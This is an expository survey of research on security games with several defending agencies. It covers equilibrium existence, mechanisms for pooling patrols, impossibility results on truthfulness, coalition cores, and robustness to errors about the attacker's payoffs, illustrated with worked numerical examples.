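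The theorem also assumes that every agency wants every attack to fail. Gan and colleagues note that if an agency wants an attack on some target to succeed, there may be no ε-equilibrium when ε is small. Their proof fails in this case because it relies on every agency being worse off when the attacked target has less coverage. The assumption seems safe for two police forces in the same city but less certain for rival countries that patrol the same waters, which is one of the situations the model is meant to describe.

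### How "may not exist" became "always exists"

The 2018 paper states that an equilibrium may not exist, whereas later papers by the same group state that one always does. The results are consistent, because the later papers define equilibrium differently. In the 2020 paper, an equilibrium consists of a set of plans X and a target t, which must be one of the attacker's best choices. The condition is that, for every agency i and every set of plans X′ that differs from X only in agency i's plan,

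min Uᵢ(X′, t′) ≤ Uᵢ(X, t),

where the minimum is over all the targets t′ that are best for the attacker after the change. An agency that considers a new plan still expects the attacker to break ties against it, but all the agencies accept that the attacker will strike t as long as nobody deviates.

Gan and colleagues explain that these equilibria are exactly the limit equilibria of 2018, because a tiny reduction in the coverage of t makes t the attacker's only best choice. Under the new definition, even the game with targets A and B has an equilibrium, in which B has coverage 1/2 and the attacker strikes B. In the three-target example, the equilibrium consists of the plans with coverage 0.618 and an attack on B. The agencies still have to keep slightly away from the tie to be sure of the result.

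Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, adopt the same convention and explain why the agencies should not be optimistic about deviations. If they were, no set of plans would be stable, because an agency could "deviate" by keeping its plan unchanged and expecting the attacker to choose a different target. In the three-target example, the first agency could leave its patrols unchanged and expect an attack on C, while the second did the same and expected an attack on A.

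*Defense coordination in security games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of this work, gives the later form of the existence result, that an equilibrium always exists and a computer can find it efficiently. According to Song and colleagues, the group proved this by extending the water-filling method, both for agencies that draw their patrols independently and for agencies that coordinate. In the three-target example, coordination would raise coverage from 0.618 to 2/3, as it did in the 2013 example. Both existence results assume that a patrol protects one target at a time, and Song and colleagues show that an equilibrium may not exist when each patrol follows a schedule.

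## Rules for pooling patrols between agencies, and why none has every desired property (2020 to 2022)

Independent agencies waste patrols even when they settle on stable plans. Two vessels that each visit a target on half of all days cover it on 75% of days if they choose their days independently, and every day if they take turns. In 2020, Gan and colleagues asked whether agencies with different priorities could avoid this waste by handing their patrols to a joint planner. They found that the agencies often cannot agree on how to do this, even though they face the same attacker and all want every attack to fail.

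But a joint plan also determines which target will be attacked, and each agency would prefer a target it considers unimportant.

### Four properties

A mechanism is a fixed rule that makes a joint plan from the payoffs each agency reports for every target. The planner already knows how many patrols each agency has and what the attacker values. The mechanism sets the coverage of every target and, when several targets are tied as the attacker's best choice, selects which one the attacker will strike. The planner can make the attacker prefer that target by reducing its coverage by a tiny amount, as a single defender can.

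A single random draw assigns all the pooled patrols, so no two need to cover the same target. With K patrols, the planner can achieve any set of coverage probabilities that are each at most 1 and add up to at most K.

Gan and colleagues look for a mechanism with four properties:

- Efficiency: no other feasible plan is better for some agency and worse for none.
- Utility guarantee: every agency gets at least its utility in a limit equilibrium of the game without coordination. The strong guarantee uses the agency's best equilibrium as the benchmark, and the weak guarantee uses its worst.
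- Truthfulness: no agency can gain by misreporting its payoffs, whatever the others report.
- Obedience: if the planner can only recommend patrols, no agency can gain by ignoring its recommendations. (The 2020 paper calls this individual rationality.)

The strong guarantee is impossible even without the other three. In the game from the previous section with two agencies and two targets, each agency fully protects its own priority, and the attacker may strike either target in equilibrium. Suppose an agency loses 5 from a failed attack on its own priority and 1 from a failed attack on the other target. Each agency loses 1 in its best equilibrium. But the attacker strikes only one target, and the agency that cares more about that target loses at least 5. Even if the planner tossed a coin to decide where to draw the attack, each agency would lose 3 on average. Pooling cannot help because no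 patrol in this game is wasted.

### Why agencies have a reason to lie

If the weak guarantee is the only requirement, a planner who knows the agencies' priorities can easily satisfy it by computing an equilibrium and having the patrols follow it. But only the agencies know their priorities, and Gan and colleagues prove that with three or more targets, no truthful mechanism provides even the weak guarantee. This holds even if the mechanism does not have to be efficient and all the agencies have non-overlapping payoffs.

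The proof treats the mechanism as an election in which the agencies vote and the "winner" is the target that the attacker strikes. It then applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If at least three candidates can win, any voting rule that always picks a single winner either has a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. The argument has four steps:

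1. Take a game in which two agencies have one patrol each, any other agencies have none, and all targets are identical to the attacker. Payoffs depend only on an agency's ranking. With three targets, an attack on its most important target gives it 0 if the attack succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. The next target gives 1 or 1.5, and the least important gives 2 or 2.5.
2. Any target can win. Suppose all the agencies would most like an attack on C. Two patrols cannot fully protect three targets, so in equilibrium every target has the same coverage, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the attack were going elsewhere, an agency that patrols C could withdraw from it and draw the attack there. The attacker therefore strikes C in every equilibrium, and a mechanism with the weak guarantee must also choose C.
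3. If no agency can gain by lying to the mechanism, no voter can gain by lying in the election. By the theorem, some agency is then a dictator.
4. Take another agency that has a patrol, and suppose that its ranking is the reverse of the dictator's. The attack goes to its most important target, and it gets at most 0.5. Without coordination it could keep its patrol at that target permanently, the attacker would go elsewhere, and it would get at least 1. The mechanism therefore breaks the weak guarantee.

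The result depends on a strict definition of truthfulness, under which honesty must be an agency's best choice whatever the others report. It leaves open whether honesty could be best on average, given what an agency expects the others to report. It also doesn't cover cases with only two targets, where a simple majority vote gives no agency a reason to lie.

### A mechanism that is efficient and leaves no agency worse off

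If the planner can trust the reports, efficiency and the weak guarantee are compatible. Gan and colleagues show this with a mechanism that maximises the agencies' total utility within limits:

1. From the reported payoffs, compute a limit equilibrium with the 2018 algorithm and record each agency's utility in it.
2. For each target t, use linear programming to find the coverages that give the agencies the highest total utility if the attacker strikes t. No agency may get less than its recorded utility, no target may be more attractive to the attacker than t, and the coverages must be feasible with K patrols.
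3. Choose the target for which this total is highest, and use the coverages found for it.

At least one of the linear programs always has a solution, because the planner can reproduce the equilibrium's coverage. Pooled patrols never meet, so this takes no more patrol time than independent patrols need, and usually less. The result is efficient because any plan that was better for one agency and worse for none would also have met the limits in step 2 and had a higher total. The calculation takes polynomial time. For 100 targets, it requires finding one equilibrium and solving 100 linear programs.

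Adding up utilities assumes that the agencies measure their losses in comparable units. An agency that states its losses in larger numbers has more influence on the choice among efficient plans. The proof of efficiency would work with any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer equal ones.

The earlier game with two patrols and three identical targets illustrates the mechanism. One agency ranks the targets A, B, C in order of importance, and the other ranks them C, B, A. In equilibrium, every target has coverage 0.618 and the attacker strikes B. Step 2 rules out an attack on A or C, because it would leave one of the agencies worse off than in equilibrium. The attack must therefore be on B, so B's coverage cannot exceed that of the other two targets. Since the three coverages can add up to at most 2, the best the planner can do is 2/3 for each, with very slightly less at B.

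Each agency's expected loss falls from 4.15 to 4. That is a modest reward for giving up control of a patrol.

### What lying can achieve

An agency can gain far more from the attacker switching targets than from better coverage. Suppose the city police and the Coast Guard have one patrol each, and both consider A the most important of three identical targets. The police rank B second and C third, while the Coast Guard ranks C second and B third. An agency loses 10 if an attack on its first priority succeeds and 7 if it fails. The losses are 6 and 3 for its second priority, and 2 and 1 for its third.

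In some equilibria of this game the attacker strikes B, which the Coast Guard prefers, and in others the attacker strikes C, which the police prefer. In the 2018 procedure, the attacker strikes the last target that the agencies fill. If the police go first, that target is B. The planner then raises coverage from 0.618 to 2/3, and the police lose 4 while the Coast Guard loses 1.33.

Now suppose the police claim that B matters more to them than A. Under the procedure, they fill B first and spend the rest of their time at A. The Coast Guard then has to finish protecting A, and C is filled last. The attack moves to C, and the two agencies' losses are swapped.

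The Coast Guard can also exaggerate by claiming that C matters more to it than A. The next table shows the results, with the police's expected loss first in each pair.

| | Coast Guard honest | Coast Guard exaggerates C |
|---|---|---|
| Police honest | Attack on B (4, 1.33) | Attack on B (4, 1.33) |
| Police exaggerate B | Attack on C (1.33, 4) | Attack on A (8, 8) |

If both exaggerate, the planner draws the attack to the target that both agencies most want to protect. Without coordination this could not be an equilibrium, since either agency could station its patrol at A. Exaggerating does not hurt the Coast Guard when the police are honest, and it makes a lie by the police backfire, so the Coast Guard has a reason to exaggerate if it suspects that the police might.

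Pooling saves the police about 0.15 when they are honest, while a successful lie saves them 2.67, about 18 times as much. The payoffs are invented, but the comparison suggests that agencies with a common enemy may still find it hard to pool their patrols, because the benefit they share can be much smaller than what they could gain by lying to each other.

### When the planner already knows an equilibrium

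In one special case, Gan and colleagues recover truthfulness while keeping efficiency and the weak guarantee. The agencies must have non-overlapping payoffs, and the planner must know a genuine equilibrium before asking for reports, perhaps because the agencies have already settled into one. Every target must also have some but not full coverage in that equilibrium.

The planner keeps the attack at the same target and raises that target's coverage as far as the pooled patrols allow. Every agency benefits from this, whatever its payoffs, so the planner doesn't need to ask for the payoffs and the agencies have nothing to lie about. In the game with the police and the Coast Guard, a planner who knows that the current equilibrium leads to an attack on B would raise coverage there to 2/3.

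This plan is efficient because moving the attack to any other target would harm at least one agency. In the known equilibrium, every target has at least one agency patrolling it. If that agency had wanted the attack there, it would already have withdrawn its patrols.

The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because this mechanism uses information that the theorem's assumptions exclude. The mechanism also gives a lasting advantage to whichever agency the existing equilibrium favours. The police would continue to face attacks on B, even though an equilibrium with attacks on C was equally possible. The proof covers only what agencies say once the equilibrium is known. An agency that expected its patrols to become the benchmark might change them beforehand to start from a better position.

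### When the planner can only recommend

So far, the planner has controlled the patrols directly. If the agencies keep control, the planner can still make one random draw for all of them and privately tell each agency where to go. Each agency can then follow its instructions or replace them with its own rule, such as going to A whenever the planner says B. The attacker observes the resulting patterns and responds.

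The efficient plan passes this test in the game where one agency ranks the targets A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The planner can send one agency only to A and B and the other only to C and B. Neither agency can then draw the attack to the target it would prefer, for the same reasons as in equilibrium.

Gan and colleagues prove that this is not always possible. Their example has three agencies with one patrol each and five targets. All the agencies have non-overlapping payoffs, with these rankings:

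| Agency | Targets, from most to least important |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | C, B, A, D, E |
| 3 | E, D, C, B, A |

Targets A, B and C are each worth 1 to the attacker if unprotected, and D and E are each worth 0.7. Any protected target is worth 0.

Without coordination, the attacker strikes B in every equilibrium. As in the earlier game, no equilibrium has an attack on A, C or E, because each is some agency's top priority. Agency 3 can also prevent an attack on D by dividing its time equally between D and E. Each would then be worth at most 0.35 to the attacker, who would strike one of them only if A, B and C each had coverage of at least 0.65. But two patrols that move independently can give three targets at most 0.618 each.

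The weak guarantee therefore requires that the joint plan also lead to an attack on B, because an attack on any other target would be worse for at least one agency.

Efficiency determines the coverages. The planner has to use all three patrols and make all five targets equally attractive to the attacker. Under any other plan, the attacker would strike some target with less coverage than it could have had, and every agency would be better off if the planner restored the missing coverage. If A, B and C have coverage c, and D and E have coverage d, then

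1 − c = 0.7(1 − d) and 3c + 2d = 3,

so c = 27/41 ≈ 0.659 and d = 21/41 ≈ 0.512.

(The 2020 paper gives 24/31 and 21/31. Those values do make the attacker indifferent, but they add up to about 3.7 patrols, and the agencies have only three. The argument works with the correct values too.)

Agencies 1 and 2 would not obey an order to patrol D or E, because both would rather see an attack on either of these targets than on B. If the planner sent one of them to D, that agency could skip the patrol. D would then be the attacker's only best choice, and the agency would be better off. Only agency 3 can be trusted to patrol D and E, and it has one patrol. The coverages of the two targets can therefore add up to at most 1, but efficiency requires them to add up to 42/41. No plan can be efficient, provide the weak guarantee and be obeyed by all three agencies.

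The plan fails by only 1/41 of a patrol, so the example shows that the properties can conflict, but not that the conflict does much harm. The 2018 procedure gives an equilibrium of this game in which B has coverage of about 0.629. The agencies would all follow that plan, since an equilibrium always has the obedience property. Requiring obedience in this game therefore lowers coverage at B by at most 0.03 compared with the efficient plan.

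However, falling back on an equilibrium generally means giving up all the benefit of pooling. A planner would like the best plan that the agencies would still obey. In many games, linear programming can find such plans, because a player's payoff from a random plan is the average of its payoffs from the individual actions. That is no longer true when an attacker responds to the plan as a whole, and Gan and colleagues left the problem open in 2020. Their impossibility results rule out some combinations of the four properties, and their 2022 journal version presents mechanisms for all the others.

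### Pooling without an attacker

People with different priorities can sometimes pool resources without these conflicts. Gan and colleagues compare the agencies in their model to donors who give jointly to charities. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) studies donors who judge a distribution by whichever of their chosen charities gets the least relative to what they want for it. With these preferences, there is always exactly one distribution in which no donor wants to redirect a contribution, and it is efficient. A planner can compute it and tell each donor where to give.

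Security games have two features that this problem lacks. A second patrol at the same target is wasted, whereas a second donation to the same charity adds to the first. An agency can also sometimes benefit by leaving a target exposed, while no donor can benefit by withdrawing money from a charity. Gan and colleagues attribute their negative results to the second feature, in which agencies compete to drive the attacker towards targets that matter more to someone else.

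### Payments and threats

None of the mechanisms so far involves money. Suppose moving the attack to another target would reduce one agency's loss by 30 and increase another's by 3. The weak guarantee may rule out the change, although the first agency could compensate the second.

Payments raise a different problem when agencies can choose not to join. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) study networks in which each user's investment in security also protects others. They prove that no system of taxes and rewards can always produce the best investments, make every user willing to join and avoid a deficit at the same time. Under one standard scheme, every user is willing to join but outside money may be needed, while another balances its budget but may leave some users better off outside.

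For example, suppose a harbour radar costs 7 and would save each of three agencies 4. If one agency refuses to contribute, the other two still save 8 in total, so they buy the radar anyway and the third benefits without paying. Every agency would therefore rather refuse than pay anything, and nobody is left to cover the 7. If the radar cost 9, two agencies would not buy it alone, so a refusal would mean no radar, and each agency would willingly pay 3.

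Naghizadeh and Liu's distinction exposes a gap in the weak guarantee, which ensures only that an agency that joins is no worse off than if nobody coordinated. An agency deciding whether to join will instead compare joining with staying out while the others coordinate. With two agencies, the two comparisons are the same, but with three or more, an agency might do better by staying out even if the guarantee holds.

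A coordinator with its own money can avoid the deficit problem. In *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider agencies with overlapping areas and a coordinator who can reimburse part of an agency's loss if an attack on a particular target succeeds. The agency then has less reason to guard that target and can leave it to another agency, which reduces overlap. In simulations with five agencies and 50 possible targets, their method of choosing the reimbursements protected the targets much better than paying nothing, while other optimisation methods barely improved on paying nothing. But the model assumes that everyone's payoffs are known. If reimbursement depended on the losses an agency stated, the agency would have a new reason to exaggerate them.

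The coordinator also has to allow for the possibility that the agencies will settle on any of several equilibria. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three policies, each of which leads to one of three equilibria at random. With numbers filled in, the coordinator's payoffs might be:

| Policy | Possible payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 0, −90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 87, 87, −3 | 57 |

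An optimist chooses policy 1 for the chance of 90, and a pessimist chooses policy 2 to avoid any loss. Both get 0 on average, although another policy is worth 57.

Threats can also keep parties from leaving an agreement. In *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019) study general games with several leaders, who decide in turn whether to join a joint plan or leave and respond to it as followers. A mediator announces in advance what the remaining leaders will do after each possible departure. There is always an agreement that no leader wants to leave, and it can be efficient among all such agreements.

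However, the announced response to a departure may be a punishment. In one example, the punishment leaves the remaining player with 0, although that player could get 1 by leaving too. A stricter version excludes threats that nobody would want to carry out, and agreements that meet it also always exist. If the agreement must be efficient after every possible departure as well, there may be none.

Gan and colleagues object that this approach can force players to cooperate by threatening them with something worse than the original situation. They also point out that an agency with patrols to run usually cannot become a follower, and that players may gain at others' expense by misreporting their preferences.

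### What a higher authority could change

Gan and colleagues conclude that voluntary coordination may not be enough for agencies to use patrols efficiently. A higher authority, such as a national government, might be able to give them orders, but how much this helps depends on what it can compel them to do.

If the planner can direct the patrols, it no longer has to worry about whether the agencies will follow its plan. With three agencies and five targets, it could send agency 1 to D for the missing 1/41 of the time and achieve the efficient plan. But it would still have to learn the agencies' priorities, and controlling the patrols does not make the agencies report them honestly, because the theorem on truthfulness already assumes that the planner has this control.

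An authority that can also compel agencies to take part no longer needs the utility guarantee. It can then achieve both efficiency and truthfulness by choosing the plan that is best for one particular agency, such as the one that contributes the most patrols, and breaking ties by a fixed rule. This can leave the other agencies much worse off. In the game where two agencies rank the targets A, B, C and C, B, A, an authority that served only the first agency would draw the attack to C. The second agency's loss would rise from 4.15 to 8, and their combined loss from 8.29 to 9.33, even though every target would be better protected than before.

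The authority could instead use its own estimate of the harm from each attack. It would then face the single-defender problem and need no reports from the agencies. This may also serve the public better, since the guarantee protects the agencies' interests, which may not reflect the harm to passengers or residents. But if the authority knows less than the agencies about their targets, it may rank those targets badly, and asking the agencies for help would again give them an incentive to exaggerate.

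Only some of the agencies might pool their patrols, an arrangement between a voluntary scheme for everyone and an order from above. Gan and colleagues suggest this for further work, along with negotiation and contracts.

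## Coalitions of defenders, and solutions that survive errors about the attacker (2021 to 2022)

Pooling need not involve every agency. Two police forces with similar priorities could merge their schedules and leave out the Coast Guard, or all three could merge and two could later leave. Gan and colleagues had shown that no rule for pooling patrols can have all the properties the agencies would want. In 2021, Mutzari and colleagues instead looked for groupings and joint plans that no set of agencies would want to abandon.

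### What a coalition can do

A coalition pools its members' patrols and acts as one defender. Different coalitions still draw their daily patrol assignments separately, so only the grand coalition, which contains every agency, avoids sending two patrols to the same target.

Agencies in these games cannot pay each other, so a joint plan has to suit each of them separately. A coalition's results also depend on the patrols of the agencies outside it, because the attacker compares all the targets. The simplest theory of coalitions therefore does not apply, since it assumes that each group earns a sum of money that depends only on who belongs to it, and that the members divide the sum.

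The model therefore has to specify how outsiders react when a group breaks away. Mutzari and colleagues assume that all the remaining agencies unite and take revenge by trying to choose patrols that leave at least one member of the group no better off. A breakaway succeeds only if every member gains no matter what the outsiders do. The core is the set of arrangements from which no group, whether one agency, several or all of them, can successfully break away. Game theorists call this version the α-core.

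The 2021 model keeps the pessimistic tie-breaking rule, so Mutzari and colleagues define the core as a limit, as the 2018 paper did for equilibrium. An arrangement is in the core if it is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of arrangements from which no group can break away and make every member better off by ε.

### A stable grand coalition

Mutzari and colleagues' main result is that the core always contains an arrangement with the grand coalition, and that a computer can find one in polynomial time. Their proof applies to games in which the patrols run out before any target the attacker might choose is fully covered, and they say the results extend to other games.

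The algorithm is the 2018 water-filling procedure, except that the agencies pool their patrol time, so their contributions to a target add up. As before, the attacker strikes the last target to be filled.

Suppose three agencies have one patrol each and guard four targets that are identical to the attacker. An agency's ranking of the targets never depends on their coverage. Three patrols can give every target coverage 3/4, and the agencies contribute as follows:

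| Agency | Targets, from most to least important | Time at A | Time at B | Time at C | Time at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | D, C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

C is the last target to be filled, so the attacker attacks it. Without coordination, the 2018 procedure also leads to an attack on C, but every target has coverage of only 2/3.

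Agencies 1 and 2 would both prefer an attack on D. Suppose they break away together and agency 3 leaves its patrol where it was. To make D the softest target, they need more than 3/4 coverage at each of the others. If they assign 3/4 of a patrol to each of A and B, they have 1/2 left for C. When all three agencies coordinated, that half and agency 3's quarter added up to 3/4. The two groups now draw their patrol assignments independently, so coverage at C is only 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8, and the attacker still strikes C. No other division of the two patrols raises coverage at A, B and C above 0.7 at once.

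The general proof uses the same response. If the outsiders keep their contributions in place, any target the attacker now prefers must have lost coverage, so some member of the breakaway group had been protecting it. That member had filled that target no later than the last target, and an attack on that target is at least as bad for the member as the attack it was trying to escape.

Mutzari and colleagues concede that revenge may not be a credible threat in general, since outsiders might harm themselves by carrying it out. This objection applies much less to the arrangement their algorithm finds, because the outsiders only have to keep doing what they were doing. Other arrangements in the core may depend on harsher threats.

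### Efficiency, lying and computation

Every arrangement in the core is weakly efficient, meaning no other arrangement is better for every agency. The paper's abstract calls the whole core Pareto efficient, but the theorem does not rule out another arrangement that is better for some agencies and worse for none. Mutzari and colleagues prove Pareto efficiency only for the strict core, which may be empty. Under the strict core's definition, a group may also break away when just one member gains and the others lose nothing.

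They also compare their approach with the mechanisms of 2020. They argue that coalitions need neither a trusted planner nor honest reports, and that a planner could not offer the agencies anything better. The last claim is true only in the weak sense. Honest reports still matter because the algorithm has to know each agency's ranking to decide which targets it fills first. In the earlier game between the city police and the Coast Guard, the police could still move the attack from B to C by claiming that B matters more to them than A.

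Arrangements without the grand coalition are much harder to find. Mutzari and colleagues prove it is NP-hard to decide whether the core contains any, even with two agencies. Part of the reason is that an arrangement in the core must achieve the highest possible level coverage, so no patrol time can be wasted. Separate coalitions would have to divide the targets so that their patrols never met. In the example, every target needs 3/4 of a patrol, and no coalition of one or two agencies can spend all its time covering a whole number of targets, so only the grand coalition is possible.

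Checking a given arrangement against a given breakaway group is easy by comparison. For each target, the test works out how much coverage would leave every member of the group better off after an attack there. Linear programming then finds the group's best plan for keeping the attacker away from targets where it cannot reach that level. The outsiders can retaliate by protecting the remaining targets, which the group wants exposed, so the test checks whether they have enough patrols to drive the attacker to a target the group wanted to keep safe. For instance, Agencies 1 and 2 would welcome an attack on D at any level of coverage, so their best plan gives A, B and C coverage 2/3 each. Agency 3 can defeat this plan by guarding D at least two thirds of the time.

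Twenty agencies can form more than a million possible breakaway groups. If the agencies fall into a few types, with identical payoffs within each type, checking the combinations of types is enough, and three types have only seven combinations. Mutzari and colleagues left open whether a fast test exists when there are many types and no particular group is specified.

### How a small error moves the attack

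In the equilibria of 2018 and the core of 2021, the attacker is indifferent, or nearly indifferent, between targets. In 2022, Mutzari and colleagues objected that nobody knows an attacker's payoffs precisely enough to rely on this. Agencies infer these payoffs from incomplete data, and the attacker may miscalculate or misjudge the patrols.

One of their examples reuses the earlier game in which a lone defender gets 3 or 2 from an attack on the first of two targets but only 1 or 0 from an attack on the second. This time the defender has a single patrol. The attacker gets 1 from success at either target and 0 from failure, so the defender should give the first target slightly less than half its time. The table shows what happens if the attacker actually values success at the second target at 1.02:

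| Coverage of the first target | Defender's utility if the estimate is right | Defender's utility if the second target is worth 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 2.50 (optimistic rule) | 0.50 |
| 0.499 | 2.499 | 0.501 |
| 0.490 | 2.49 | 2.49 |

The usual small adjustment, in the second row, protects the defender against an unfavourable tie but not against a 2% error. A margin ten times as wide protects against that error and barely lowers the defender's payoff.

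With several agencies, the same error redistributes the losses among them. In the earlier game with two agencies and three targets, the agencies steered the attack to B by lowering B's coverage from 0.618 to 0.612. If the attacker values a successful attack on A at 1.02 instead of 1, it strikes A, which raises the first agency's expected loss from 4.16 to 8.15 and lowers the second agency's from 4.16 to 1.38.

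For a single defender, researchers often handle such errors by planning for the worst case. Mutzari and colleagues argue that this fails with several defenders because they have no worst case in common. The error that ruins the first agency's plan helps the second. If each agency planned for its own worst case, the agencies would be preparing for attackers with different payoffs who strike different targets.

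### An attacker whose choice is not certain

They instead treat the attacker's choice as random but concentrated on the best targets. An attacker's behaviour function turns the expected payoffs at all the targets into a probability of attack for each. The function must change smoothly, and the probability of attack on a target must rise with the expected payoff there. The relative odds of attack on any two targets may depend only on the payoffs at those two.

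Two small numbers, δ and ρ, describe how concentrated the attacker's choice is. The attacker chooses a target with probability below ρ if another target's expected payoff to the attacker is more than δ higher. (The 2022 paper writes ε for ρ and ζ for the tolerance in an approximate equilibrium.) Softmax is one function that meets this condition when n is large enough. It makes the probability of attacking a target with expected payoff u proportional to eⁿᵘ, so a larger n makes the attacker favor targets with higher payoffs more strongly. For δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, n = 250 is large enough.

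Each agency's utility is now an average over the possible attacks, and all the agencies use the same probabilities. They therefore no longer hold contradictory beliefs at a tie, and a tiny change in a plan no longer makes any agency's utility jump.

Smoothness alone does not guarantee an exact equilibrium, because the standard existence theorem also requires quasiconcave payoffs. Suppose an agency with one patrol fears an attack on A but would tolerate one on B or C, and the three targets are identical to the attacker. The agency can draw the attack to B by covering A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0 and 0.7, or to C with 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Averaging the two plans gives 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, so the attacker goes to A and the agency does worse than under either plan.

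Mutzari and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium exists, with a polynomial-time algorithm to find it. For every game there are constants B and C such that, if δ and ρ are small enough, the algorithm's plans are an ε-equilibrium with

ε = Bδ + Cρ.

As in the 2021 paper, the simple version of the proof assumes that the agencies have too few patrols to make an attack almost certain to fail. The 2018 theorem gave an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero, whereas here ε depends on how unpredictable the attacker is and shrinks to zero as the attacker's choice becomes certain.

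The construction also starts from the 2018 procedure:

1. Find the level at which the agencies' patrol time is exactly enough, and record how each agency ranks the targets at that level.
2. Raise the goal line slightly and run the procedure again with the same rankings. The last target now falls short of the line, and it becomes the only likely target.

In the game with two agencies and three targets, the first step gives 0.618. If the goal line rises to 0.63, each agency spends 0.63 of its time at its own priority and 0.37 at B, which gives B coverage of 0.603. A softmax attacker with n = 250 then strikes B more than 99% of the time, and B remains the attacker's best target even if success at A is worth 1.02. Each agency's expected loss is about 4.19, compared with 4.15 for an attack on B at the exact tie.

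In the 2018 model, a pessimistic agency gains nothing from a tie, but in the new model a near-tie gives the first agency a real chance that the attack will go to C, which it would prefer. The wider margin also removes this incentive, because the agency would need 1.04 patrols to bring A and B up to C's coverage of 0.63, and it has only one. It could make an attack on A more likely, but that would be worse for it than an attack on B. It could also add protection at B, but it would gain little before B stopped being the likely target.

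### How much error the plans survive

Mutzari and colleagues call a solution η-robust if it remains a solution in every game that differs from the original by at most η in each payoff and each probability of attack. They prove that any ε-equilibrium of their model is an η-robust (ε + bη)-equilibrium, where b is a constant for the game. This follows almost directly from the smoothness of the behaviour function.

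The constant b matters a lot because it grows as the attacker discriminates more sharply between targets. In the example with one patrol, the construction gives coverage of 0.49 to the first target and 0.51 to the second. Mutzari and colleagues calculate that no other plan could improve on this by more than 0.265 against any attacker with δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. Against a softmax attacker with n = 250, the actual possible gain is below 0.01.

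If each of the attacker's payoffs is wrong by 0.01 in the least favourable direction, the two targets tie, the attacker strikes each half the time, and the defender gets 1.5. Widening the margin, with coverage of 0.47 at the first target, would give the defender about 2.47 with or without the errors. That is a gain of about 0.97, although the 2022 paper puts the possible gain under errors of this size at no more than 0.665. An agency should therefore base its margin on how wrong its estimates might be as well as on how predictable the attacker is.

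### The core when the attacker is uncertain

The 2021 algorithm does not carry over unchanged to the new model. With a wider margin, its arrangement still resists any breakaway by some of the agencies, but all of them together may now want to change it. Mutzari and colleagues show this with two agencies, one patrol each and three targets that are identical to the attacker. For simplicity, the agencies' payoffs are the same whether an attack succeeds or fails:

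| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 | Attack on target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | 1 | 300 | 2 |
| Agency 2 | 300 | 1 | 2 |

The algorithm leads to an attack on target 3, and each agency gets 2. But if the agencies fully protect target 3 and leave the other two equally exposed, the attacker strikes each of those half the time, and each agency's expected payoff is 150.5. Under the pessimistic rule, each agency assumes the attack will hit its own worst target and give it a payoff of 1, so this plan is worse for both in the older model.

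Mutzari and colleagues add a linear program to find an arrangement in the new core. The program finds the attack probabilities that maximize the agencies' total utility while giving each agency at least as much as before. Very small differences in coverage then produce approximately those probabilities. The resulting arrangement is always in the approximate core, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

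To find the equilibrium, the agencies only have to know δ and ρ, but to divide the attack between targets in chosen proportions, they have to know the behaviour function itself. The proportions are also sensitive to small changes in the attacker's values. If a softmax attacker with n = 250 values success at target 1 at 1.01 instead of 1, it strikes target 1 about 92% of the time, and agency 1 gets about 24 while agency 2 gets about 277. Both still get more than 2, so the arrangement stays in the core, but agency 1 loses most of what it expected.

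The results also depend on whether the outsiders can unite. In the γ-core, a stricter version, outsiders must respond separately, which makes breaking away more attractive. Mutzari and colleagues give an example with four agencies that have one patrol each and six targets that the attacker values equally. Agencies 1 and 2 get 0 or 1 from an attack on any of the first three targets and 5 or 6 from an attack on any of the last three. Agencies 3 and 4 have the opposite preferences.

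If agencies 1 and 2 break away together, they can give each of the first three targets coverage 2/3. Agencies 3 and 4, drawing their patrols separately, can give each of the last three at most 0.618. The attack therefore almost always goes to the last three, and agencies 1 and 2 get at least 4 each. Agencies 3 and 4 can likewise get at least 4 each by breaking away together. But in any arrangement, agencies 1 and 2 get 4 each only if the first three targets are attacked at most 40% of the time, and agencies 3 and 4 only if those same targets are attacked at least 60% of the time. No arrangement satisfies both pairs, so the γ-core is empty. The example depends on the difference between 2/3 and 0.618, which is the coverage two agencies lose on each target when they don't synchronise their patrols. A similar example shows that the γ-core can also be empty in the older model.

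### Leaders who may become followers

Castiglioni and colleagues also use responses to departures to hold a group together, but they give those who leave a different role. They build on Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, who studied a single leader that commits to a random plan for all the players. The leader does at least as well this way as in any correlated equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. (A correlated equilibrium is a plan in which a mediator privately tells each player what to do and nobody gains by disobeying.)

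With several leaders, each time one leaves, the remaining leaders decide again whether to stay, and the mediator's plan may depend on who left and in what order. The remaining leaders must carry out their instructions, while followers, including leaders who have left, obey only if they have nothing to gain by disobeying.

A stable agreement always exists because the mediator can choose one correlated equilibrium and use it no matter who leaves, so leaving changes nothing. But if the outcome after every departure must also be efficient, a stable agreement may not exist. In an example with three leaders, the first and second would each get 2 by leaving, but no joint plan gives both of them 2.

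The kind of threat also affects how much computation is needed. If any punishment is allowed, finding the best agreement for ten leaders takes 12 optimisation problems, in which the mediator works out the harshest response to each leader's departure. If the agreement must also ensure that no leader wants to leave after any earlier departure, the known method for finding the best one needs up to 5,121. Finding an agreement of this stricter kind that isn't necessarily the best takes only 11.

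Castiglioni and colleagues criticise the earlier security models because an exact equilibrium may not exist in them and because they rely on the special structure of security problems. Their own solutions exist in every finite game, but this guarantee depends partly on how followers behave when they are indifferent. In a security game, the attacker would be a follower who receives a recommended target and attacks it unless another is strictly better. The attacker would therefore break every tie the way the mediator wants, which a police force can hardly count on.

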